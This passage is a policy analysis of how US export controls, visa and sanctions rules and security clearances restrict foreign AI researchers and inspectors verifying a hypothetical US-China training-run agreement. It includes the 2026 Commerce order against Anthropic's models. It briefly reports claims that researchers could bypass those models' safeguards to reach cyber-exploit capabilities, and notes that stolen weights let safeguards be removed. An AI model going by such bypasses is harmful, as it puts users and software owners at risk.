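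Section 734.7 excludes published technology and software from the regulations, so anyone may explain a method from a public paper to any foreigner. Section 734.8 also excludes fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely, if the scientists intend to publish and have not accepted secrecy for commercial or national security reasons. Government-funded projects can lose this protection if they come with national security controls. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) lists examples of such controls, including government review before publication and limits on the participation of non-citizens.

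A company that keeps its training methods secret can't use either exclusion. As AI companies publish less, more of what their engineers know comes under the regulations without any change in the law.

### Which AI technology needs a licence

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 added an entry for model weights (a model's parameters) to the control list, where it remained for nearly two years. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, the entry covered closed weights (those the developer keeps private) of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It exempted models with openly available weights and closed models weaker than the best open ones.

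In May 2025 the Commerce Department told its staff not to enforce the rule. A year later, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the rule was still legally in effect (*U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*, 2026). Many accounts, including Harvard Law Review's, nevertheless say that the department rescinded it in May 2025. The entry for model weights remained until 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

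No other entry appears to cover model weights, training methods or AI source code in general. But unpublished methods and code are still "subject to the EAR", so the Commerce Department can require a licence for them at short notice.

| What a foreign person receives | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Published paper, open code or open weights | Outside the regulations |
| Unpublished training method or source code | Subject to the regulations, but with no general entry on the control list |
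| Closed model weights | Probably "technology", but with no entry of their own since 19 November |
| Technology for advanced AI chips | On the control list, with licence requirements for China and many other countries |
| Answers from a model used online | Using the model is not an export under BIS's long-standing guidance, but an answer may contain listed technology |

The entries for chip technology do not decide every case, because some controls on shipments abroad may not apply to foreign staff inside the United States. The last row matters more to AI companies than to their customers. For example, according to Just Security, testing a model for dangerous biological or cyber capabilities before its release could produce controlled information for whoever runs the test.

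### An inspector's question in California

Suppose the United States and China have agreed to limit the size of training runs. A Chinese inspector visits a company's laboratory in California and asks an American engineer how the company's training method works.

The inspector is a "foreign person". The University of Pittsburgh tells its staff that the definition also covers international organisations and foreign governments, so it would make little difference if an international body sent someone from a neutral country instead.

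As with the Chinese engineer, it is probably safe to give a bare fact about compliance, such as that the run used 40,000 chips for three months. Explaining how the company managed with so few chips is a release if the method counts as technology and the company has not published it. The engineer may repeat what is in a public paper, but not the unpublished adjustments that made the method work.

Even then, the engineer would probably not need a licence under the control list as it stood in December 2026, because the list has no general entry for training methods. But if the method depends on the design of a new AI chip, explaining it could release listed chip technology. The Commerce Department may also have sent the company a letter requiring a licence for the technology. It can do this, for example, for anything subject to the EAR when it sees an unacceptable risk that the item will reach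 Chinese or Russian military intelligence. Officials could more easily argue that this risk exists with an inspector who reports to Beijing than with an ordinary customer.

Moving the interview to Geneva would not avoid the controls, because oral exchanges abroad are also releases. Under section 734.14 of the BIS regulations, sharing controlled technology with a Chinese national in Switzerland counts as a re-export to China.

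So the law allows more than a nervous engineer might expect. But the engineer would have to classify each answer during the conversation, knowing that a mistake could be an export violation. Most engineers would refer the question to the company's lawyers. If the lawyers decided the answer needed a licence, the company would have to apply for one for that inspector and wait while the suspicious training run continued.

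An agreement could deal with this by naming the inspectors and the subjects they may ask about. BIS would have to add a matching exception to its regulations so that answers on those subjects needed no licence. The regulations already contain such an exception, in section 740.11, for exports to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons for official inspections. American companies must also help check compliance with the chemical weapons treaty. Under *§ 721.1*, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, they must open their records to American agencies and, if necessary, supply knowledgeable staff to help read them. A similar duty in an AI agreement would have to extend to foreign inspectors.

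The exception would also have to override any later private letter to the company. Otherwise the Commerce Department could use such a letter to withdraw what the United States had promised. Engineers would also need protection from prosecution for honest mistakes, since few would take that risk to give an inspector a fuller answer.

### The order to Anthropic

On 9 June 2026 the American company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use. A related model, Claude Mythos 5, was available to a smaller group. Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter about both models. Anthropic received it at 5:21 p.m. and had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

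According to News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), the letter required a licence before any export of the models, "including deemed export", to any country or foreign person. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The company could not sort its users by nationality in so little time, so it switched off both models for every customer, including Americans. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that the letter had given no details of the security concern.

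The department issued the directive as an "is informed" letter, which it uses to tell one company privately that it needs a licence for something. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. No earlier letter had covered every foreigner.

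Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is the power concerning foreign military intelligence.

The letter did not give the facts behind the order, but public reports did. According to Mayer Brown's summary of those reports, an American company had told senior officials that researchers could bypass the models' safeguards. This would give users access to cyber capabilities, including finding unknown software flaws and writing code to exploit them. Officials worried that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere could misuse such models.

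Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had seen involved a few minor, previously known flaws that other public models could also find. It did not think a narrow bypass justified recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said the administration had told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the vulnerability or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Sacks's account comes second-hand from The State of AI's *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic* (2026). The two accounts disagree mainly about how serious the flaw was, and the government has not published evidence that would settle the question.

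On 26 June Lutnick eased the order for Mythos 5 only. The new letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), exempted Anthropic's foreign employees, as well as a list of approved organisations and the foreigners who worked for them. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, ending the order after 18 days. According to DW, which cites a letter that Reuters saw, Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look for security risks and deal with them proactively.

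### Whether using a model exports it

Critics argued that the department had no power to issue the order. The deemed export rule applies only when someone releases technology or source code, and a customer who types a question and reads the answer sees neither the model's weights nor its code. BIS had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if the user receives no code or controlled technology. Mayer Brown points out that Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which would be unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

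The Commerce Department could answer that a foreign laboratory can copy much of a model's ability by training another model on its answers to a huge number of questions, a practice known as distillation. The Harvard essay compares this to working backwards from object code. A skilled programmer can recover something like the source code that way, yet the deemed export rule explicitly excludes object code. If that laborious route does not make sharing object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a chat with a model one.

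The letter's worldwide scope is also hard to explain. The rule on military intelligence names particular countries, but the letter applied even to a British engineer in San Francisco. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave officials some factual basis to worry about foreign intelligence services, but it finds no precedent for a licence requirement that applies regardless of both country and use.

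Four members of the House of Representatives, two of them Republicans, asked Lutnick on 18 June for the evidence and the criteria. Their letter, which the Office of Rep. Liccardo published, also asked whether openly available models had the same capability and whether the department had followed the interagency process in the 2018 Act. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and none was required. Meanwhile, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada had sued to overturn the order.

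The critics have the better argument about customers, but their argument is weaker for Anthropic engineers who work directly with the weights. Those engineers have the model itself, and the Harvard essay concedes that access to weights is probably a release of technology. The exclusion of foreign insiders, which matters most to a verifier, may therefore be the easiest part of the order for a future administration to defend. The department would have less trouble in court if it let foreign customers chat with a model and barred only foreign employees from its weights and source code.

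### Proposals to bar foreign staff

The Information's *Anthropic Ban Stirs Concerns at OpenAI and Beyond* reported renewed fears of a crackdown on foreign talent. According to Just Security's summary of that report, administration officials had already suggested barring foreign employees at American laboratories from frontier models. Industry objections kept the idea out of an executive order on AI in early June. The account depends on a single outlet, and no official text of the proposal is public, so it's unclear whether officials meant all foreigners or only those from certain countries.

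OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff that the company had argued forcefully to the government that leadership in AI depends on hiring the best people from anywhere. Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* suggested that a rule like the June order could make it illegal to develop frontier models, because so many foreigners work on them. That would be true only if companies could neither get licences nor replace those people. A company could probably continue with fewer staff, though more slowly.

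Just Security cites an estimate that about 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were foreign-born or had studied abroad. A ban on foreign persons would affect a smaller share, because the estimate includes naturalised citizens, green-card holders and Americans with foreign degrees. The companies do not publish how many of their researchers are on temporary visas, which is the relevant figure.

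Just Security proposes an alternative, the technology control plan, which aerospace and chip companies have long used. The plan specifies who may see which controlled technology and under what conditions. The company screens staff, possibly with the government's help, and gives most of them the access they need while keeping a few away from the most sensitive work. An AI company would also record employees' prompts to its internal models and the models' outputs, because a model can produce controlled information that no stored file contains.

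Such a plan would leave many more foreigners inside the companies than a ban would. But the employees it bars from the weights or the weapons tests might be those a verifier would most like to question, and its records could help an employer find out who had talked. The records would also be valuable evidence if an agreement gave inspectors the right to read them.

### Fewer foreign insiders

If American companies had to replace their foreign staff with citizens, the number of insiders might stay the same, but fewer of them could return to a home country whose government might be willing to listen to them.

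Unlike the Chinese controls described earlier, which keep knowledgeable people inside the country, the June order did not stop anyone from leaving the United States. An Anthropic engineer from France could have flown to Paris on 13 June and talked to anyone, subject to the company's confidentiality rules and the export controls on unpublished technology. The engineer would still have known everything they had learned up to the day before. But the order prevented them from learning more about the two models, so the damage to a verifier would have grown with each week the order lasted.

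A restriction attached to a model is also quick to impose. Exit approval requires officials to decide which people are important and then review each trip, whereas Lutnick excluded all of a company's foreign employees within hours by sending it one letter. Nearly a week later, many at Anthropic still did not know why the government had acted, according to NDTV's *US Order on AI Models Leaves Anthropic Workers Confused*, which draws on the *New York Times*.

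The order would also have obstructed inspectors. Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic had worked with Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, to test the model's safeguards. As part of a foreign government, the institute would presumably have needed an American licence to repeat those tests between 12 and 30 June. A verifier checking a model's abilities directly, without interviewing anyone, could also need a licence.

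Employees who want to talk to an inspector would also have to worry about restrictions they have never heard of. The government does not publish "is informed" letters. This one, which warned of criminal and civil penalties, became public only because Anthropic announced it and Bloomberg obtained a copy. An engineer at another company might not know whether their employer has received a similar letter, and asking the company's lawyers before the meeting would reveal the plan to talk.

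## Visas, sanctions lists and AI conferences

Visa officers decide whether foreign researchers can come to an American laboratory, and the deemed export rule then limits what they may learn there. The main American visa measures of recent years select people by nationality, university or type of visa, so they affect AI researchers along with many others. Sanctions lists can have a similar effect. In March 2026, a link to the wrong list briefly shut large Chinese companies out of one of the main AI conferences.

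### American visa rules

| Measure | Whom it covers | Terms when issued |
|---|---|---|
| Proclamation 10043 (May 2020) | Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support "military-civil fusion" | No entry on student or exchange visas, until a president ends the rule |
| Visa revocations (announced May 2025) | Chinese students, including those with Communist Party connections or in "critical fields" | Cancellation of existing visas, with no published criteria |
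| H-1B fee (September 2025) | Employers who hire skilled foreign workers from outside the United States | $100,000 for each new petition, for twelve months unless extended |

Military-civil fusion is China's policy of sharing technology between civilian and military users. Under Proclamation 10043, which exempts undergraduates, a person can have a disqualifying tie through study, employment, research or funding. The US government did not publish a list of the institutions covered, so applicants might not learn that their old university was one of them until a consular officer refused the visa. In September 2020 the State Department said it had revoked more than 1,000 visas under the rule.

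The people this excludes would be unusually useful to a verifier. For example, a graduate of a university that works for the Chinese armed forces may have former classmates in military AI projects and would know which laboratories do that work.

The 2025 visa revocations are harder to assess. Secretary of State Marco Rubio promised to revoke Chinese students' visas "aggressively", but two weeks later President Trump said Chinese students were welcome. In August 2025 the State Department said it had revoked more than 6,000 student visas that year. That figure covered all countries, and most cases involved overstaying or breaking the law, so it doesn't show how many AI researchers lost their visas.

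The risk of being refused a visa can discourage researchers from leaving the country, even if officials rarely refuse one. A Chinese doctoral student in California whose visa has expired can usually stay to finish the degree, because the visa governs entry and not the length of stay. But after a conference in Seoul, the student would need a new visa to return, so the safe choice is to skip the conference.

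The $100,000 H-1B fee applies regardless of nationality. It generally doesn't apply to foreign students who graduate in the United States and take a job there, because the government does not charge it when someone already in the country changes status. A company recruiting from Beijing or Bangalore would have to pay it. A leading AI company can afford the fee for a researcher it badly wants, but a university group often can't.

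American scientists who spoke to The Wire China in April 2026 named visa restrictions as one of several obstacles to working with Chinese colleagues. Another was the legacy of the China Initiative, a programme from Trump's first term that was meant to counter economic espionage but mainly targeted scholars of Chinese heritage. A computer science professor at a leading public university said it had become very hard to find any applicant from Tsinghua or Peking University. It is unclear from one professor's account how much of this is due to visas, to fear, or to the better jobs now available in China.

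### Empty places in Bremen

Moving a conference out of the United States does not remove the visa problem. In August 2026 the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) met in Bremen, Germany. China had the most registrations, with 669, two more than Germany, according to *IJCAI 2026 复盘局*, a report by the Chinese technology news site 雷峰网. The site's reporter saw far fewer Chinese participants in the halls than would be expected from that number. An Bo, a senior member of the programme committee, told the reporter that a large part of the reason was strict visa officers at the German consulate in Guangzhou, who had turned down many applicants.

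The organisers did not count how many registered people turned up, so the only evidence for the gap is one reporter's impression and An's explanation. The gap is still plausible, because conferences usually require an author to register for each accepted paper, and IJCAI had 541 Chinese papers. Many of the 669 could therefore have registered to get a paper published, whether or not they travelled to Germany.

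Chinese authors had submitted more than 4,000 papers, over 60 per cent of the total. Anyone judging contact by the published proceedings would have concluded that Chinese and Western researchers were meeting on a large scale.

### The wrong list in the NeurIPS handbook

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) chose Sydney as its main site for December 2026, with smaller meetings in Atlanta and Paris. American law still applied because the foundation that runs the conference is based in San Diego.

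The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) administers the relevant sanctions. Its strictest list names "Specially Designated Nationals" (SDNs), with whom Americans may do almost no business. NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility* explains that peer review, editing and publishing count as services, which the NeurIPS Foundation may not provide to an SDN. The foundation therefore rejects papers from anyone it reasonably believes represents or is affiliated with an SDN.

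OFAC also keeps lists with much narrower consequences. One names Chinese companies with military or surveillance links and bars Americans from investing in their securities, but it does not bar anyone from reviewing their papers.

The handbook NeurIPS released on 23 March 2026 barred institutions under American sanctions and linked to OFAC's general search tool, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* (2026). The tool searches the narrower lists as well as the SDN list. Read literally, the handbook excluded Huawei, SenseTime and other companies that American reviewers could lawfully deal with, and The Wire China understood it to exclude those companies' collaborators too.

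On 27 March the organisers apologised and changed the link. NeurIPS (2026) blamed a miscommunication between the foundation and its lawyers, and said it had never meant to go beyond what the law required. The explanation is credible, since the foundation gained nothing from the broader rule and dropped it within four days. The corrected policy explicitly accepts institutions that OFAC classes as "Non-SDN". It also wrongly places OFAC in the State Department instead of the Treasury, which suggests that the organisers did not know sanctions law well.

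Press accounts have confused the two lists. *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization* (Tang, 2026) reported that the new rule excluded the roughly 873 Chinese entities on the SDN list, but those entities were off limits both before the handbook appeared and after the correction. An AI-generated timeline in Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) puts Huawei and SenseTime on the SDN list. If they were on it, the correction would not have helped them.

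The episode had precedents. In an opinion article for the Chinese news site Huanqiu, Wang Feiyue recalled that the engineering society IEEE had restricted Huawei staff from reviewing papers in 2019. Wang also cited complaints that NeurIPS had turned away accepted papers by Russian authors in 2025 because of their institutions.

### A boycott with gaps

The China Computer Federation, the country's main professional society for computing, responded on 25 March by calling on Chinese computer scientists to stop reviewing for NeurIPS and submitting papers to it. According to Huanqiu, it also threatened to remove NeurIPS from its catalogue of recommended conferences if the organisers did not correct the policy. Chinese universities use that catalogue in promotions and performance reviews.

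On 27 March a much larger body, the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), stopped accepting applications for funding to attend NeurIPS. Baptista reported for Reuters that NeurIPS issued its correction soon afterwards, on the same day. Some researchers outside China had also protested, including Tan Zhi Xuan of the National University of Singapore, who refused to review and later welcomed the correction.

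The apology did not end the funding halt by the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), which had kept its position when The Wire China wrote about the dispute in April and does not appear to have publicly reversed it since. The measure was narrower than some reports implied. Under CAST's *Statement* (2026), applicants for CAST projects could no longer present a NeurIPS 2026 paper as a representative achievement, but CAST would still recognise the paper's influence if a Chinese scientific society had evaluated it. The halt covered only CAST's money, so a university or company could still pay for a researcher's flight to the conference.

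Fear of career damage probably kept more people away than the loss of a grant. A Chinese scientist who had helped run NeurIPS reviewing in earlier years told The Wire China that many colleagues would not submit because they thought a paper there might look "politically incorrect" and damage their careers. Another researcher, whose co-authors were in several regions and companies and had different constraints, was undecided.

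Some mainland researchers did take part. The organising committee listed on the NeurIPS website included people from Peking University and the Chinese company Ant Group. The programme listed an invited talk in Sydney on 8 December by Tie-Yan Liu of Beijing's Zhongguancun Academy. 网易's *NeurIPS 2026 首度跨三洲办会！刘铁岩成国内高校院所特邀演讲第一人* (2026) called Liu the first scholar from a mainland university or research institute to give an individual invited talk at the main site. The day after the conference opened, 网易's *刚刚，NeurIPS 2026最佳论文出炉！* (2026) reported that a paper with authors from the Shenzhen Research Institute of Big Data was a runner-up for best paper.

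These cases rule out a complete boycott, but they don't show how many others stayed away. The organisers had not published attendance by country when the conference opened. The China Computer Federation had recently downgraded another conference, IJCAI, from its top category to its second, and Chinese authors still supplied most of the submissions. 雷峰网 concluded that people may overrate the influence of the federation's catalogue. The comparison is only partial, because a lower grade just makes a paper count less toward promotion, whereas submitting during a boycott can look disloyal.

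### What a verifier could learn at a conference

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), held in Seoul in July 2026, best shows who attends when a large Chinese contingent can travel. 雷峰网's *ICML 2026现场直击* describes stands and dinners where technical leaders, paper authors and recruiters from Chinese companies talked to participants. Alibaba had more than 170 accepted papers and Tencent more than 50. Luo Fuli, who leads the team behind Xiaomi's MiMo models, gave a talk on the newest series and appeared at the company's stand the next day. Huawei sent senior engineers.

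Reports had emerged six weeks earlier that some Alibaba staff needed approval to leave China. The requirement did not stop the company from staffing its stand, but it may have affected who went.

A scientist advising a verifier could learn a good deal at an AI conference about who works with whom. Author lists show who contributed to a paper, but the scientist could also find out in conversation who has changed teams since then and whose opinion the others defer to. This would help the verifier choose people for formal interviews and notice when important names are missing from a staff list.

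A researcher who stops attending a conference after presenting every year may have moved to a secret project. But visa refusals, boycotts and exit controls make such absences much weaker evidence, because they also keep away researchers who are not doing secret work.

Visa trouble that affects all researchers equally can still make a secret project much harder to detect from conference absences, as some invented figures show. Suppose that in a normal year 5 per cent of ordinary researchers stay away, as do 80 per cent of those who have moved to a secret project. Absence then raises the odds that a researcher has moved to the project by a factor of 16. Now suppose that visa trouble independently keeps 40 per cent of everyone at home. The share absent rises to 43 per cent of ordinary researchers (1 − 0.95 × 0.6) and 88 per cent of the secret group (1 − 0.2 × 0.6), and the factor falls to about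 2.

Learning about new methods is a weaker reason to attend, at least for methods described in the papers. Papers for NeurIPS 2026 were due in May, seven months before the meeting. One of the four winning papers, in which Nvidia researchers describe a way to train reasoning models one subject at a time, had been online for a year.

Talks can cover more recent work. In its announcement of Liu's talk, 网易 mentioned a deployment in which 300 AI agents worked together for two months on the later training of a model with about 400 billion parameters. A verifier could ask whose model it was, which data centre the agents used and how many people supervised them. The deployment was public before the talk, but only someone attending could ask Liu those questions informally in person.

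Trust between individuals is harder to document, but it may matter most when an insider is deciding whether to report a violation. An engineer who suspects one has to judge whether a foreign inspector is competent and discreet, which is easier if the two have discussed research at a conference before. Mengye Ren of New York University told The Wire China that there were very few collaborations between the United States and China, if any, and that people worried about even giving a talk at a Chinese university. If scientists in the two countries avoid each other for years, few of them will have such acquaintances when an agreement has to be verified.

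Two researchers can also talk privately at a conference without drawing attention, since it isn't odd for them to leave a hall together. This is harder at a company dinner, where managers and recruiters are present. Employers may also decide who travels. For the main research tracks, NeurIPS (2026) guaranteed only one place per accepted paper, for an author the team nominated in advance, and other co-authors had to compete with the general public for places. It then divided presenters among Sydney, Atlanta and Paris, partly by lottery if a site filled up, so a Chinese engineer and the American colleague they hoped to see could have ended up on different continents.

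Confidential information can also leak from conferences. Wang wrote that a leak during peer review for another 2026 conference, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), exposed the names of Chinese reviewers, some of whom then suffered public attacks and malicious complaints. An insider would have reason to hesitate before contacting anyone through a conference's messaging system.

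A verifier cannot tell from any of this whether a state is keeping an agreement. A company could present 170 papers in Seoul while a small team at home trained a forbidden model. Low turnout proves just as little, as the Bremen consular refusals show. At most, a verifier can get a better idea of whom to question under rules that require an answer.

### Papers and online contact as substitutes

A verifier can collect much of the basic information without travelling. Praas, Spanz and colleagues (2025) used public records to map the institutions behind every accepted paper at NeurIPS 2025 and identified Beijing, Shanghai and San Francisco as the main hubs. In a similar analysis of more than 5,000 papers at ICLR 2026, described in The Star's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* (2026), mainland China accounted for about 44 per cent of the output of the top 50 institutions. Analysts could track a single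 laboratory in the same way.

Methods also spread across borders through openly released models. Delip Rao of the University of Pennsylvania told The Wire China that innovations from DeepSeek and from Alibaba's Qwen models had changed practice elsewhere in the industry. But a company chooses which papers and models to release, and it is unlikely to release evidence of a violation. Public material is therefore a poor substitute for meeting researchers in person, when one might make an unplanned remark at a poster or look uncomfortable when someone mentions a project.

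Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney analysed 1.4 million publications from 25 years and found that collaboration between China and the United States in AI peaked in 2019. It has declined since, even though researchers can read each other's papers and talk by video. This suggests that these tools alone were not enough to keep collaboration going, but it is weak evidence that online contact cannot replace meeting in person, because political pressure discourages shared authorship however people communicate.

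Sanctions can also restrict online contact. Neuromatch, an American non-profit that teaches computational science online, needed an OFAC licence to enrol students and pay teaching assistants in Iran. OFAC had renewed the licence in previous years but refused in April 2026, according to Neuromatch (2026), which says it followed the same procedure as before.

In 2004, however, OFAC reversed a ruling that would have required journals to get permission to edit papers from embargoed countries, so the IEEE could continue publishing work from Iran and Cuba, according to The Transmitter. An AI agreement could include a similar standing exemption for scientific meetings and inspectors' calls. If the contact instead depended on a licence that expired each year, officials could end it by declining to renew the licence.

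## Security clearances and background checks for AI staff

American AI researchers with a security clearance usually have to ask permission before they travel abroad. They must also report some foreign friendships, and they promise to keep the government's secrets for life. No law requires the staff of AI companies to hold clearances, but the companies need cleared people for classified government work, which several of them now do.

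### What a clearance holder agrees to

Normally only American citizens qualify for a US security clearance. An applicant fills in a long questionnaire that includes questions about close foreign contacts and recent travel abroad. Investigators check the answers against records and, for a Top Secret clearance, interview people who know the applicant. After the clearance is granted, government systems keep checking the holder's criminal, financial and other records. This continuous vetting has largely replaced a fresh investigation every five or ten years.

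The reporting duties come from Security Executive Agent Directive 3, in force since June 2017. The Director of National Intelligence, as Security Executive Agent, sets clearance policy for the whole government. Before a private trip abroad, a clearance holder must submit an itinerary and get approval. The holder must also report the names of foreign travelling companions, any planned contact with foreign governments, companies or citizens, and the reason for that contact. The agency may refuse a trip it considers an unacceptable risk.

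Someone who travels after being refused approval can lose the clearance and any job that depends on classified work. But the directive contains no instruction for border officers to stop anyone at the airport, so a refusal is closer to the workplace rules for Chinese officials than to an exit ban. Agencies can waive advance approval, so the burden on an AI engineer depends on which agency sponsors the clearance.

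Clearance holders do not have to report casual meetings with foreigners in public. They must report continuing relationships with foreigners that involve affection or personal obligation, and any contact with a foreigner, online or in person, that involves exchanging personal information. Discussing a published paper at a conference in Seoul would probably be exempt, but swapping family news over dinner afterwards would probably have to be reported. Clearance holders must also report any unofficial contact with a known or suspected foreign intelligence organisation, even a single meeting.

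Clearance holders must also report on each other. The directive's list of what they must report includes heavy debts, alcohol abuse, an unwillingness to follow security rules and any activity that raises doubts about a colleague's eligibility. If an engineer confides in a cleared colleague about a plan to approach a foreign inspector, that colleague must therefore report it.

These reporting duties cover private contractors as well as officials. According to *SEAD 3 Unofficial Foreign Travel Reporting*, a page from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, a 2021 rule extended them to more than a million cleared employees at 12,000 company sites. The agency also requires a security briefing before foreign travel, according to its page *Report a Security Change, Concern, or Threat*. People with access to especially sensitive intelligence need a further clearance to visit countries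 the agency considers hazardous.

People no longer have to report their travel once they lose access to secrets, but they must still keep those secrets. Everyone who receives access signs a permanent non-disclosure agreement with the government. People who have handled the most sensitive intelligence must also submit any writing that touches on it for official review before they publish, even after they leave. In 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take the profits from a book that Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, had published without review, even though the government did not claim it contained classified information.

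For a Chinese engineer on the exit-approval list, the main restriction ends once the engineer leaves the country. The secrecy obligations that come with an American security clearance still apply abroad, so a clearance holder who moves to Geneva can commit a crime by disclosing classified information in answer to an inspector's question.

### How many AI staff hold clearances

No AI company appears to have published how many of its staff hold security clearances. In February 2026 OpenAI agreed to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) mentions cleared engineers who will work alongside the government and cleared safety and alignment researchers who will stay involved. The researchers matter more to a verifier, because they are among the people most likely to recognise a dangerous project and object to it.

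An undated OpenAI job advertisement, *Personnel Security Specialist*, describes a "high-volume operational queue" of clearance requests, briefings and visits. That suggests more than a handful of people, but it could mean dozens or hundreds. Corsummit, a website with no named author, lists eight companies whose AI the Pentagon approved for its classified networks in May 2026, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI but not Anthropic. Such an approval covers a company's systems, so it is weak evidence of how many employees hold clearances.

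Classified testing may increase the number of AI staff who need security clearances. An executive order of 2 June 2026 told agencies to develop a classified process for measuring what AI models can do in cyber attacks. Developers can choose to give the government up to 30 days' access to their most capable models before wider release, and the order explicitly rules out a licensing requirement. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, the Skadden lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues still advise developers to consider which staff will need clearances to deal with the evaluators.

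Most of these jobs involve deploying or testing an existing model. The people who design training methods and run the largest experiments may never need a clearance, so the clearance system probably covers only a small part of the frontier workforce. It could still cover the important part if a government moved a forbidden project into a classified programme.

### Memorandum 11 and help with vetting

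President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security about a week before the Commerce Department's June 2026 order to Anthropic. Section 4(c) of the memorandum, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), directs the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with "willing" companies to protect the most advanced AI. These partnerships may include "assisting with personnel vetting", sharing threat intelligence and improving security at data centres.

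The memorandum does not oblige any company to accept, require laboratory staff to hold clearances, or define vetting. An agency could check a name against its databases and give the company a recommendation, which is far less than a clearance and would put no lifelong duty on the employee. The agencies had 120 days, until early October, to develop the partnerships. The memorandum does not require anyone to publish which companies joined.

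Another part of it could bring more AI researchers into secret work. Section 5(b) orders the government to create a reserve of outside AI experts it can call on for national security problems. The text does not mention clearances for them, but they could hardly help with classified problems without access to classified information.

### The security case

Companies have good reasons to check who works near their models. A model with two trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up four terabytes, which fits on a drive that an employee could carry out in a pocket. Whoever obtains the file gets the result of a very expensive training run and can remove the model's safeguards, and the owner can't recover the stolen copy. Passwords and encryption offer limited protection against an employee whose job includes moving the weights.

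Theft would also undermine an AI agreement, because a state could respect a limit on its own training runs and still gain a forbidden model by stealing one. A verifier therefore has an interest in good security on both sides.

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, by Mitch, Malone and colleagues at RAND (2025), examines seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and outlines four options for securing frontier AI. The strictest would need a new law, under which a body in the Commerce Department would set standards for all high-risk developers and enforce them with audits, in-person inspections and government attempts to break in. A second option would make security a condition of selling AI to the government, and a third would have the industry certify itself.

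Wider access to government vetting is part of the fourth and loosest option, voluntary cooperation. Mitch and colleagues rate its security benefit low because companies can decline to take part. Section 4(c) of Memorandum 11 closely resembles this option. The strictest option, by contrast, includes protected whistleblower reporting, because regulators also want to hear from insiders when a company cuts corners. Governments can strengthen security without further silencing insiders, provided that the law gives those insiders someone to report to.

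Just Security proposes that companies base the depth of background checks on how much damage an employee could do. Most staff would only have their immigration status checked and their names screened against sanctions lists. People who query unreleased models or test them for weapons-related abilities would also face questions about their foreign contacts. The few who could copy raw model weights or switch off safeguards would go through something close to a security clearance investigation, with continuous vetting. The SL5 Task Force, which works on defenses against the most capable state attackers, has proposed a similar tiered system.

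California law requires an employer that uses an outside firm for a background check to disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry and offer the person a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these requirements can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a company should not show a candidate a counterintelligence assessment. If the government did the checks under Memorandum 11, it could withhold the details and tell the company only whether to grant access, but the employee would then find it hard to contest a mistake.

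Graded vetting would let most foreign insiders keep their jobs, but it could still discourage contact. Just Security recommends export rules for weapons technology as a template, and those rules treat regular travel to certain countries and continuing contact with their nationals as warning signs. An engineer from Shanghai who wants to keep working with model weights might, without being told to, see fewer old classmates and skip a workshop in Beijing.

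ClearanceJobs, a trade site, describes a congressional provision written for the Intelligence Authorization Act that directs the government to produce an "AI Security Playbook" covering the protection of model weights, insider threats and clearance decisions. The playbook would be advisory, and the provision as described does not require private researchers to hold clearances.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Effect on staff at AI companies |
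|---|---|---|
| Directive 3 | In force | Travel and contact duties for those with access to classified information |
| Memorandum 11, section 4(c) | In force for agencies, voluntary for companies | Possible government help with background checks |
| Classified testing under the June order | Voluntary | Some staff may need clearances to take part |
| RAND's government-enforced standards | Proposal | Security duties for every high-risk developer |
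| Graded vetting | Proposal | Deeper checks for staff with access to weights or dangerous tests |

If Congress went further and required clearances for everyone with access to frontier weights, the citizenship rule would exclude most foreign staff from that work. Everyone who remained would have signed the government's secrecy agreement, including people who now owe confidentiality only to their employer.

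### A cleared engineer sees a violation

Suppose the United States and China have agreed to cap the size of training runs. An AI company's engineer, who has a Top Secret clearance and works on a classified Pentagon project, notices that one of the project's runs is well over the cap.

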